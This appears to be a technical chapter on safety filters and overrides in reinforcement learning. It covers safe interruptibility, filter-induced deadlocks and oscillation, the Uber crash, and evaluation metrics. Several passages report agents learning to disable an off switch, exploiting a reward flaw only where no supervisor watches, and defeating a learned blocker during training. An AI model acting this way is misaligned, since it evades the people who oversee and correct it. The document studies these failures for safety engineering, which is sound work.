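An example adapted from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows the difference. A robot can do a steady job that earns 0.9 per step or a better one that earns 1. The better job takes it through a place where an operator interrupts it half the time, and an interrupted step earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, the steady job is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 in total, and the better job would be worth 2 without interruptions.

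Q-learning bases the next state's value on its best action, even if the operator has just prevented that action. Its target for starting the better job is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the robot learns to prefer that job. Empirical Sarsa uses the actions the system executes. Where interruptions occur, carrying on is worth at most 2 and being interrupted at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, an average of at most 1.5. The target is then at most 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is less than 1.8, so the robot learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the policy, so its estimates approach those of Q-learning as random exploration fades.

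Empirical Sarsa accounts only for future overrides. Q(s, a) is the value of a once it has been executed, so it does not reflect the chance that an override will replace a in the current state. The algorithm therefore has a state incentive but no policy incentive. It may also never converge, because for some override rules no policy satisfies its equations.

Other methods maximize reward directly. An evolution strategy, for example, tries many variants of the policy and repeatedly adjusts it towards those with the highest total reward. That total reflects every present and future override, so the method has both incentives, even without information about the override rule.

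### Three small environments

Langlois and Everitt tested these four algorithms in three small simulated environments. In the first, the reward has a flaw that the policy can exploit both in a simulation and in the real task. A supervisor aborts the real task if the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation. Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs.

The policies from Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor stopped them. The policy from empirical Sarsa chose to work in the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Although Q-learning and virtual Sarsa received the least reward, Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable here because their behaviour shows the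 supervisor that the reward is wrong.

The other two environments are grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. In one, an operator may halt the robot on the way to its goal unless the robot first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the other, the robot can drink whisky for a small reward, but random moves then replace nine in ten of its actions. The paper reports 10 training runs per algorithm in one place and 15 in another.

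| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

No algorithm did what its designers would want in both cases. The operator's halt and the whisky have the same form in the model, since each replaces the policy's action with another. An algorithm that takes such replacements into account avoids the whisky but disables the switch. One that ignores them leaves the switch alone but fails to protect the robot from damaging itself. The result for virtual Sarsa and the off switch is the least certain, because individual runs moved back and forth between disabling the switch and leaving it alone.

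### Safe interruptibility

Five years earlier, Orseau and Armstrong had studied this problem for agents that people can switch off. They describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do more important work outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot learns from these interruptions, it may start to stay indoors more often, although nobody meant to change its task.

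Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not change what it finally learns, which must be to act as well as the best policy would if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa lacks it because it learns from executed actions. Their "Safe Sarsa" restores the property by drawing the next action in the target from the policy, as virtual Sarsa does. They also show that an idealized learner for any deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense, on average over time.

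The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require the system to keep trying every action in every state. If an operator always prevents an action, the algorithm cannot learn its value, so the system must ignore some interruptions during training. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the share it ignores at step t can be 1/log t, which is about 7 per cent after a million steps. Replacing the 1 with a smaller constant lowers this share but also slows exploration. Ignoring some interruptions may be acceptable if the robot only gets wet, but not if a car is approaching a line it must never cross.

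Langlois and Everitt generalize the result from temporary interruptions to any override, including one that depends on the whole policy. They also show that the algorithms differ because of which next action each uses in its target. Leike and colleagues had suspected that the difference depends on whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning.

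### Proposed or executed action in the data

Q-learning ignores overrides only if the data record the executed action. If the data record the proposed action, with the reward and next state that followed, Q-learning estimates the value of proposing an action. That estimate includes the full effect of any override, because the override is then part of the environment.

This lets the designer avoid the trade-off between the switch and the whisky. When an operator intervenes, the system can record the executed action, so that the policy does not learn to resist. The system can record the proposed action when the whisky or a worn motor changes it, so that the policy learns to avoid the damage. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the change depends on just the state and what the policy does there. It fails if the change depends on how the policy would act elsewhere, as with the supervisor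 who runs simulations.

Recording only executed actions also leaves the algorithm with no data on any action the filter always blocks. In the earlier example, the car could earn 12 by speeding up, 10 by holding its speed and 4 by braking, and the filter replaced speeding up with braking. If the data contain "speed up, 4", the policy learns to hold its speed. If they contain "brake, 4" instead, the algorithm learns only about braking. A neural network will then estimate the value of speeding up from similar states, and may estimate 12. If so, the policy keeps proposing to speed up, and Q-learning also overvalues the states that lead to this one, because its targets use the highest estimate.

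One remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the filter would allow. This makes Q-learning account for the filter's future decisions, but it requires checking every action in the next state. Another remedy is to use an algorithm that never evaluates an action missing from the data. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses one such algorithm, implicit Q-learning, for teams of robots that must not collide. The algorithm trains the policy to imitate the executed safe actions, with more weight on those that led to higher rewards.

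### Reliance on the filter

A policy can earn a high reward behind a filter without learning to avoid collisions itself. In simulations by Gadipudi and colleagues, policies trained behind a filter with soft actor-critic collided in about 98 per cent of episodes once the filter was removed. The researchers explain that the filter prevents the consequences of unsafe proposals, so the algorithm overvalues them. It also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to get out of one.

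Changing the filter can expose the same weakness. Suppose a robot moving along a line is 0.2 from the boundary, and its policy always proposes a velocity of 5 toward it. A control barrier function with α = 2 cuts this to 0.4. If engineers switch to α = 10 to reduce unnecessary interventions, the filter allows 2.0, and the robot approaches the boundary five times as fast. Both filters can be sound, but the filter in effect sets the robot's speed. A policy that had learned to propose 0.3 would move at that speed under either filter.

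Reliance on a filter can also shift risk to hazards that the filter does not cover. *ShieldNN* (2020) presents a filter that keeps a simulated car a set distance from obstacles. Cars trained with it hit the kerb more often, in training and in later tests, than cars trained without it. A team training with a filter should therefore log every kind of failure, including those outside the filter's constraint.

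Penalizing each blocked action helps, as the results on training with a filter showed, but it may not stop a policy from attempting such actions while it is still learning. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person block forbidden moves in Atari games for about four hours, then trained a network, the blocker, to take over. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, it attempted a forbidden move about once in 100 episodes, despite a large penalty. The attempts stopped only when the researchers halted learning and made the policy always choose its most likely action. While learning continued, the probability that the policy gave to a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent. The researchers concluded that the policy kept forgetting what it had learned about such moves.

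#### Preparing a policy to work without its filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that a policy will rely too much on a shield that engineers switch off suddenly. It proposes gradually lowering the probability of applying the shield, so that the policy is exposed to the consequences of some unsafe actions while the shield still blocks others. Because the method deliberately permits violations, it suits simulators, or shields so conservative that entering a forbidden state is undesirable but not dangerous.

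Gadipudi and colleagues avoid violations in training by asking the filter what it would do in artificial states, without executing anything:

1. Train with the filter on, and learn from the executed actions.
2. Generate states in which robots are close to obstacles, walls or one another and moving towards them.
3. Compute the filter's action for each of these states.
4. Train the policy to reproduce these actions as well as to earn reward.

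The new method was meant to remove the need for the filter, which requires every robot's state and proposed action. With 20 robots, the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, while the policy alone took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. Without a filter, the new method's policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes when their input was limited to each robot's surroundings. Policies trained with CBF-RL, the earlier method by Yang and colleagues, collided in up to 44 per cent of episodes. But when the new method's policies received the full scene as input, they collided in up to 8.3 per cent of episodes in the hardest layout.

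For robots that control their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that if the policy never violates the barrier condition by more than ν, the barrier never falls below −ν/α. With α = 2 and a policy that exceeds its allowed velocity by at most 0.1, a robot can go at most 0.05 past the boundary, however long it runs. A safety margin larger than 0.05 therefore prevents a collision.

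In practice, a team knows only the average violation in the states it sampled. The probability of a collision on one constraint at one step is then at most

C × (average of ν²)/(αρ)²

where ρ is the safety margin and C limits how much more often the deployed robot visits any group of states than the training samples did. With C = 4, an average ν² of 0.0001, α = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 1 per cent per step. Added up over 100 steps, it reaches 100 per cent and guarantees nothing, so a long run needs a much smaller training error or a wider margin.

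#### Learned blockers

When the blocker is a trained network, the policy can learn to defeat it during training. This happened with an early version of the blocker in one of the three games that Saunders and colleagues tested. A blocker's error rate before the policy is trained is therefore a poor guide to its error rate afterwards, and a team should measure it again on the trained policy's proposals.

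### From tables to policy gradients

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Many current systems are instead neural networks trained with policy gradients, which raise the probability of a recorded action in proportion to the reward that followed. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods are easy to make safely interruptible.

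Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE and several other algorithms on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The override favoured whichever actions the policy was unlikely to choose. Over 100 runs, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa earned −0.46 on average, since they ignored the override and always chose the first action. An evolution strategy learned to use the override and earned 0.55. REINFORCE earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the override nor adapted to it successfully. This is a single artificial test, and they leave a full account of REINFORCE to later work.

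The policy's response also depends on whether the training data record the action it proposed or the action that was executed. Suppose a policy proposes speeding up 90% of the time and holding speed otherwise, the filter always makes the car hold its speed, and every step earns a reward of 1. If the data record proposed actions, the updates cancel out on average and the policy does not change. If they record executed actions, every update makes holding speed more likely, which looks like learning caution. But if every step earns a reward of -1, the same updates make holding speed less likely, so the policy proposes speeding up more and more often. Subtracting the average reward, as many algorithms do, removes both effects in this example.

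This is why *Safety Filtering While Training* requires on-policy algorithms to store the proposed action. A policy gradient then estimates how changes to the policy affect the reward of the whole filtered system. In principle, it should behave like direct reward maximization and respond to present and future overrides, although it may converge to a policy that is better only than similar policies. Markgraf and colleagues prove that some algorithms make the same updates wherever the designer puts the filter, but their proof does not cover proximal policy optimization or soft actor-critic, two widely used algorithms.

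The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* learned to avoid unnecessary overrides, which is some evidence that neural policies adapt to a filter. This supports the useful side of the state incentive, but it does not show how often a policy trained this way would disable its filter if it could.

When a policy adapts to being overridden, it usually does so during training. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that a training process responds to a change in the effects of actions, while a finished policy, whose weights are fixed, generally does not. A finished policy therefore cannot learn a way around a filter added to it, unless it has a memory and can adapt within a run. It could also learn one if it is trained further with the filter in place.

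Kenton and colleagues also question the causal diagrams that Langlois and Everitt use to identify the two incentives. Such a diagram is reliable only if the rules governing the other parts of the system do not change in response to one another or to the policy. Retraining the blocker on the policy's behaviour would violate this condition. The proofs about the update rules do not depend on the diagrams, but they assume a fixed override.

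A team can instead test for a response directly, in a simulator:

1. Train several policies with the filter as planned, using different random seeds.
2. Change the override without changing the task or its reward. For example, turn the filter off in one region, or add a switch that disables it.
3. Train the same number of new policies with the changed override.
4. Compare how often the two groups enter that region or press the switch. A difference larger than the variation between seeds means that the training process responds to the override.
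5. If the new policies seek out the gap, put the switch or the region beyond the policy's reach in the real system, or change which action the data record, and repeat the test.

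## Failures when the filter and the policy disagree

A sound filter keeps the system within its constraint but does not ensure that the system finishes its task. If the base policy keeps steering toward a region that the filter blocks, the system may stop permanently, oscillate, or end up in states not seen in training.

### Deadlock

Suppose a robot starts at (−2, 0) and heads for (2, 0), where distances are in metres, and a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0) blocks the straight path. At position (x, y), the policy proposes the velocity (2 − x, −y), which points at the goal. The filter uses the barrier h = x² + y² − 1 and returns the velocity closest to the proposed one that satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh.

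At (−1, 0), on the edge of the disc, the policy proposes (3, 0). Since h is zero there, the filter allows no movement towards the disc, and the nearest acceptable velocity is (0, 0). The robot stays still, so the policy proposes (3, 0) again. A sideways velocity such as (0, 1) would also be acceptable and would start the robot moving around the disc, but the filter does not choose it because it is farther from (3, 0) than (0, 0) is. This deadlock, like a dead end in decoding, violates no constraint but leaves the task unfinished.

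In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse undesired equilibria, which are points other than the goal where the filtered robot comes to rest. If the policy would reach its goal from anywhere without the filter, these points lie only on the boundary of the safe set. When the robot's action is its velocity, they are the points where the policy's proposed velocity is directed straight into the obstacle, at right angles to its edge. A team can search for them by checking the policy's proposals along the edge of each obstacle.

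#### When the robot escapes and when it is trapped

The outcome depends on how the robot responds to a small push. Let the policy propose (a(2 − x), −by), where a sets how strongly it steers toward the goal and b sets how strongly it steers back to the straight line between start and goal. Suppose a gust moves the robot along the edge of the disc until it is 0.1 metres off that line. The filter removes the part of the proposal that points into the disc and keeps the part along the edge.

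- With a = 1 and b = 1, the remaining part carries the robot away from the line at about 0.2 m/s. It slides round the disc and reaches the goal.
- With a = 1 and b = 5, the remaining part carries it back towards (−1, 0) at about 0.2 m/s, and it stays there.

The resting point is unstable if b is less than 3a and a trap if b is more than 3a. The factor of 3 is the distance from that point to the goal divided by the radius of the disc, so a large disc or a nearby goal makes a trap more likely. With b = 5, the trap catches any robot on the arc between (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which is a third of the disc's edge.

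A robot can stay near an unstable point for a long time. With a = b = 1, an offset of 1 millimetre grows to 10 centimetres in about 2.3 seconds. With b = 2.9, the same growth takes about 46 seconds, long enough that an operator would probably report the robot as stuck.

Retuning α does not remove the traps. Mestres and colleagues prove that α changes how fast the robot approaches the resting points, but not where those points are or which of them are traps.

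#### Shapes that trap

For motion in a plane around one obstacle of limited size, Mestres and colleagues prove that, except in borderline cases, the unstable resting points outnumber the traps by one, so the total is odd. The disc has one unstable point when b is small, and two unstable points and a trap when b is large. Inside a bounded area without obstacles, there are as many unstable points as traps, so there may be no resting points at all.

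A filter can trap a robot even in an area with no obstacles. In one example, a robot must stay inside a circle, but its controller would reach the goal along a curve that leaves the circle. At the point (3, 3) on the boundary, the controller proposes the velocity (9, 3), which is perpendicular to the boundary, so the filter returns zero velocity and the robot stops. Robots that start nearby also end up at this point.

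Dents in an obstacle are worse than round edges because sliding along the edge leads the system back into the dent. For one single-input system and a U-shaped obstacle, Mestres and colleagues found a trap inside the U that remains under every linear controller that can reach the goal without a filter. A nonlinear controller might avoid it.

#### Removing the traps

In the example with the disc, lowering b below 3a is enough. The designer can also change how the filter measures the distance between actions. The ordinary filter minimizes d₁² + d₂², where d₁ and d₂ are the changes it makes to the two components of the velocity. If it minimizes d₁² − d₁d₂ + d₂² instead, it returns (0, −1.5) at (−1, 0), and the robot starts to go round the disc, though a resting point remains elsewhere on it.

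Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, adjust the controller and the filter together by computer:

1. Draw 512 starting positions and simulate the filtered system from each.
2. Score each run by its squared distance from the goal, both at the end and along the way.
3. Change the controller's gains, α and the filter's distance measure in the direction that improves the average score.
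4. Limit each change so that the controller could still reach the goal without a filter, then repeat.

In a circular area, the method removed both a trap and an unstable point. With one round obstacle, it removed the trap and apparently left a single unstable point, the best possible result for a single obstacle. In a box with five oval obstacles, the initial design had three traps and one unstable point, and only unstable points remained after training.

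These were simulations of a robot that moves in a plane and controls its velocity directly. The method covers only linear systems with linear controllers, and its score comes from sampled starting positions, so it could miss a small trap. For a neural policy, it is often simpler to have a route planner choose a side of the obstacle in advance, so that the policy no longer aims at the middle of the obstacle.

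Logging the proposed speed, the executed speed, the value of h and the distance to the goal makes it possible to detect deadlocks. In a deadlock, the proposed speed is high, the executed speed is near zero and the robot gets no closer to the goal. A robot waiting for a pedestrian to pass produces the same pattern for a while, so an alarm needs to wait until the pattern has lasted beyond a time limit, or check whether the obstacle is moving.

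### Running away and circling

A filter can also drive a system away from its goal. Suppose a cart's action is its acceleration, and the filter enforces a rule that its velocity in m/s must be at least x − 1, where x is its position in metres. Standing still at the goal, x = 0, satisfies the rule. But at x = 2 the cart has to move away from the goal at 1 m/s or more, and the minimum velocity rises as it moves. After five seconds it is at least 149 metres from the goal, and eventually the motor reaches its limit and the cart breaks the rule.

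Every controller that obeys this rule has the same problem, so the designer has to change the rule. Mestres and colleagues prove that a constraint that causes this problem exists for every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables. When the unsafe region is bounded, as the disc is, a large enough α prevents runaways from any bounded set of starting states, but the filter then has to recompute its output more often.

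A filtered system can also circle forever. In a plane, a large enough α prevents this, but with three state variables it may not. In one example from the same paper, the system without the filter would spiral in to its goal at (0, 0, 0), but a sphere of radius 1 around (2, 0, 0) blocks it. With the filter, the system can follow a circle on the far side of the sphere, completing a turn every 6.3 seconds, whatever barrier function and α the designer chooses for that sphere. This particular circle is unstable, so a small push sends the system either around the sphere to the goal or to a standstill at (3, 0, 0).

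An alarm based on speed would miss both failures because the system keeps moving. The log should therefore include the smallest distance to the goal so far and the time since that distance last decreased.

### Oscillation

As Oh and colleagues note, a policy that doesn't account for its filter may repeat an unsafe proposal and trigger one override after another. Suppose a robot on a line must stay below x = 1 m and decides every 0.1 seconds. Its policy always proposes moving towards the boundary at 1 m/s, and its fallback policy backs away at 1 m/s. At 0.95 m, the proposal would take the robot to 1.05 m, so the filter uses the fallback, which moves it back to 0.85 m. From there the same proposal leads to 0.95 m, and the filter allows it. The robot moves back and forth between 0.85 m and 0.95 m five times a second, and the filter overrides every other proposal.

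Replacing each proposed action with the nearest safe one would stop the oscillation in this simple case, since the robot would slowly approach the boundary and stay there. A machine with momentum can still oscillate, because a filter that minimizes only the current correction lets the machine get very close to the boundary and then has to correct it sharply.

Oscillation can also undermine the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) point out in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* that engineers may not have included such rapid command changes when they measured their model's errors. The bound on those errors may then be wrong where the system is closest to the limit.

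Their remedy is to minimize corrections over the next M steps instead of one. The filter first simulates what the policy would do over those steps. It then chooses a plan that minimizes

Σ w(j) × (policy's action at step j − planned action at step j)²

where j runs from 0 to M − 1 and the weights w(j) = 0.85^j make later corrections count for less. With M = 10, the last one has a weight of 0.23. The constraints on the plan are the same as before, so the safety proof still applies, and with M = 1 the method is an ordinary predictive safety filter.

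The test used a small quadrotor with a conventional controller. The drone had to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, while the filter kept it within 0.75 metres. Near the limit, the drone swung back and forth by 16.3 centimetres on average with the ordinary filter and by 3.6 centimetres with M = 10. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps each. The smoothing filter is an ordinary filter with an added penalty on changes in the command.

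| | No filter | Ordinary filter | Smoothing filter | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of commands | 2.6 | 30.3 | 15.9 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| Largest correction (m) | – | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Total size of corrections (m) | – | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.51 | 2.03 |
| Steps corrected | – | 76 | 299 | 175 | 194 |

With M = 10, the filter intervened in 39 per cent of steps, compared with 15 per cent for the ordinary filter. It acted earlier and more gently, so the total correction fell by almost a third. Comparing the two filters only by how often they intervened would favour the ordinary one, even though it shook the drone.

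The smoothing filter corrected the most steps. In a simulation where the controller changed its commands quickly but safely, the smoothing filter intervened, while the filters without the smoothing penalty did not.

Looking further ahead takes more computing time. In simulation, each decision took about 7 per cent longer with M = 2 and 60 per cent longer with M = 10. The filter also has to query the policy for its action in a predicted state, which is impossible if a human operator is steering. A team could then use an approximate model of the operator instead.

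Training the policy with the filter can also make its commands smoother. In the figure-eight simulations described earlier, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how fast the commands changed. The average was 16.4 after ordinary training and 7.5 after training that combined filtered actions, a penalty for corrections, and safe starts. Training with only the penalty gave a lower average, 6.6, but the standard deviation was 17.1, so some of those policies must still have been very jerky.

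The most useful quantity to log here is the rate of change of the commands, with the filter on and with it off. If the rate is high only with the filter on, the cause is the interaction between the policy and the filter. It also helps to count how many times per second control passes between them.

### Unfamiliar states

A safe intervention may still lead to a state absent from the policy's training data. This is a particular risk for robots that learn by imitation, because the people who recorded the demonstrations worked without a filter. If a barrier function pushes a robot arm sideways to avoid someone's hand, the arm may reach a position that appears in no demonstration, and the policy's next proposed actions may be useless.

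Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, address this with a filter called PACS, which changes the arm's speed and leaves its path alone. It is meant for diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of actions at a time by gradually turning random noise into movements like those in the demonstrations. The filter works as follows:

1. Turn the sequence of actions into a smooth path with a speed at every point.
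2. Many times a second, work out every place the arm could reach if it continued for a moment and then braked along this path, and every place a nearby person or object could reach in that time.
3. If the two do not overlap, let the arm continue.
4. If they do, carry out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The policy's input includes camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow or stationary arm does not look unfamiliar to it.

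#### How much success the filter preserves

Römer and colleagues simulated three tasks with an object moving across a tabletop, and ran each method 100 times per task. The table shows the share of runs that completed the task.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS with braking switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
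| Barrier filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS, no contact while moving | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

With PACS, average task success was 0.72, compared with 0.70 when the system computed the same paths but never braked, so braking did not measurably reduce success. The original controller averaged 0.91, however, and on the hardest task PACS roughly halved its success. The paper's claim that PACS preserves task success therefore holds only in comparison with the system that never brakes.

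Römer and colleagues attribute most of this loss to small errors in converting the policy's gripper movements into joint movements, a step the original controller does not need. The two setups also differed in how many actions the robot carried out before the policy planned again, so it is not possible to tell from the table how much each difference contributed. A team that replaced the original controller with this system would see the whole loss regardless of its cause.

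The barrier filter had to prevent all contact with the moving object, so the fairest comparison is with the stricter version of PACS. The gap is still very large, with 0.04 for the barrier filter and 0.69 for PACS.

The results on a real arm support the claim better. There the policy's actions were already joint movements, so the system didn't need to convert them. The arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Across four combinations of task and policy, with 30 runs each, the arm succeeded in an average of 79 per cent of runs with braking switched off and 80 per cent with PACS. Without braking, it violated its safety limits in 56 per cent of time steps and at least once in every run, while with PACS it never violated them.

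In the sorting task, the arm succeeded in 80 per cent of runs with PACS and 43 per cent with a barrier filter. In the recorded paths, the barrier filter often pushed the arm out of the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy had difficulty bringing it back. In a separate test without a person nearby, the arm succeeded in 93 per cent of runs with either PACS or the policy's usual controller.

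Braking along the path works only if the obstacle moves away. If someone leaves a box in the way, the arm stops in front of it and waits in a deadlock. Römer and colleagues designed the method for moving obstacles and left stationary ones to later work. A system that meets both kinds could brake first, then plan a new path if the obstacle has not moved after a few seconds.

The log should record how far the robot is from its training data before and after each intervention, for example by measuring to the nearest position in that data, and whether the policy then completes the task. If runs fail mostly after large sideways corrections, the filter is probably pushing the robot outside the policy's training distribution.

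### Competing safety systems

Two safety systems can also interfere with each other. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This was a conflict between systems and the people responsible for them. It did not test a formal safety filter, because nobody had computed a safe set or proved that the car could always stop.

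According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. The car had approached at 45 miles per hour and hit her at 39.

Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have provided a backup, but Uber had deactivated both. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said that Volvo had designed the braking for a human driver and that it was incompatible with the automated system. The NTSB found that Uber had not replaced all the functions it switched off, and that this removed a layer of safety redundancy.

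About 1.2 seconds before the impact, Uber's system determined that a collision was imminent. It then suppressed any extreme braking or steering, according to the news site Rappler's report on the NTSB's findings. *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, attributes this to the known erratic behaviour of Uber's emergency manoeuvres. According to the article, the car alerted its operator one second later that it had begun a controlled slowdown, about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

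When the car could no longer avoid a crash, the design did not let it use emergency braking to soften the impact and left that task to the operator. The NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would have struck at about 10 miles per hour, or about 22 if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond.

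The disabled braking only partly explains the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because they were distracted by a mobile phone. It said contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to address their overreliance on automation.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving, and the NTSB found that this reduced the risk. Uber also told the NTSB that it estimated its revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

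Designers have to decide which system takes priority and whether one can be disabled. If both systems can brake, the simplest rule is to carry out the stronger request, unless braking hard would itself be dangerous, as it is when a lorry is following closely. If engineers disable one system, they have to show that the other covers everything it did, including its protection against common-cause failure.

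Engineers may add a delay before the filter intervenes so that a brief false alarm does not make the car brake hard. The filter then has to include the distance the car travels during that delay in the braking distance, just as it does for brakes that respond late.

Developers should log which safety systems are active, each system's request, which request the car carries out, and the time from the first detection of a hazard to the first braking. A long delay before braking in a near miss can alert them to a problem before anyone is killed.

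### Measures to report together

A system can score well on any one of the usual measures and still work badly. A car that never moves has no violations, and in the robot-arm simulations the barrier filter kept the arm safe, but the arm completed only 4 per cent of tasks. An evaluation should therefore report six measures from the same runs.

| Measure | How to compute it | Why it can mislead by itself |
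|---|---|---|
| Violations | Share of runs with at least one violation, and share of steps in violation | A system that does nothing has none |
| Intervention rate | Share of steps in which the filter changes the action noticeably | Early, gentle corrections raise it |
| Unnecessary interventions | Share of interventions after which the base policy alone would have stayed safe | The estimate is only as good as the simulator |
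| Size of correction | Total over the run, and the largest single correction | A deadlock can hide behind a small average |
| Task success | Share of runs completed, with and without the filter | It can be high in a system that takes risks |
| Time in fallback | Share of time under the fallback policy, and the longest single stretch | It is zero for filters that only adjust actions |

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues define two of these measures. They count a correction as an intervention only if it is at least a set fraction of the executed action, 10 per cent in their tests, to exclude rounding errors. They define the total size as the square root of the sum of the squared corrections. If a filter changes the action by 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0 in four steps, the total is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and the largest correction is 0.4. As with correction penalties, components in different units need scaling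 first.

Unnecessary interventions are the hardest to measure because, once the filter intervenes, no one can observe what would have happened without it. A team can restart a simulator from each logged state in which the filter intervened, let the base policy continue without the filter, and check whether the system stays within its limits. It should repeat this under different disturbances, since a single safe run could be luck. If the filter intervened 200 times and the policy stayed safe in every repetition for 150 of those interventions, then 75 per cent were unnecessary, and the filter is probably too cautious or its model too pessimistic.

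Evaluating task success requires two baselines, as the PACS results show. The first is the same system with only the corrections switched off, which isolates their effect. The second is the system the team would use without a filter. If the second baseline is much higher than the first, most of the loss comes from the changes made to accommodate the filter, and retuning the filter will not recover it.
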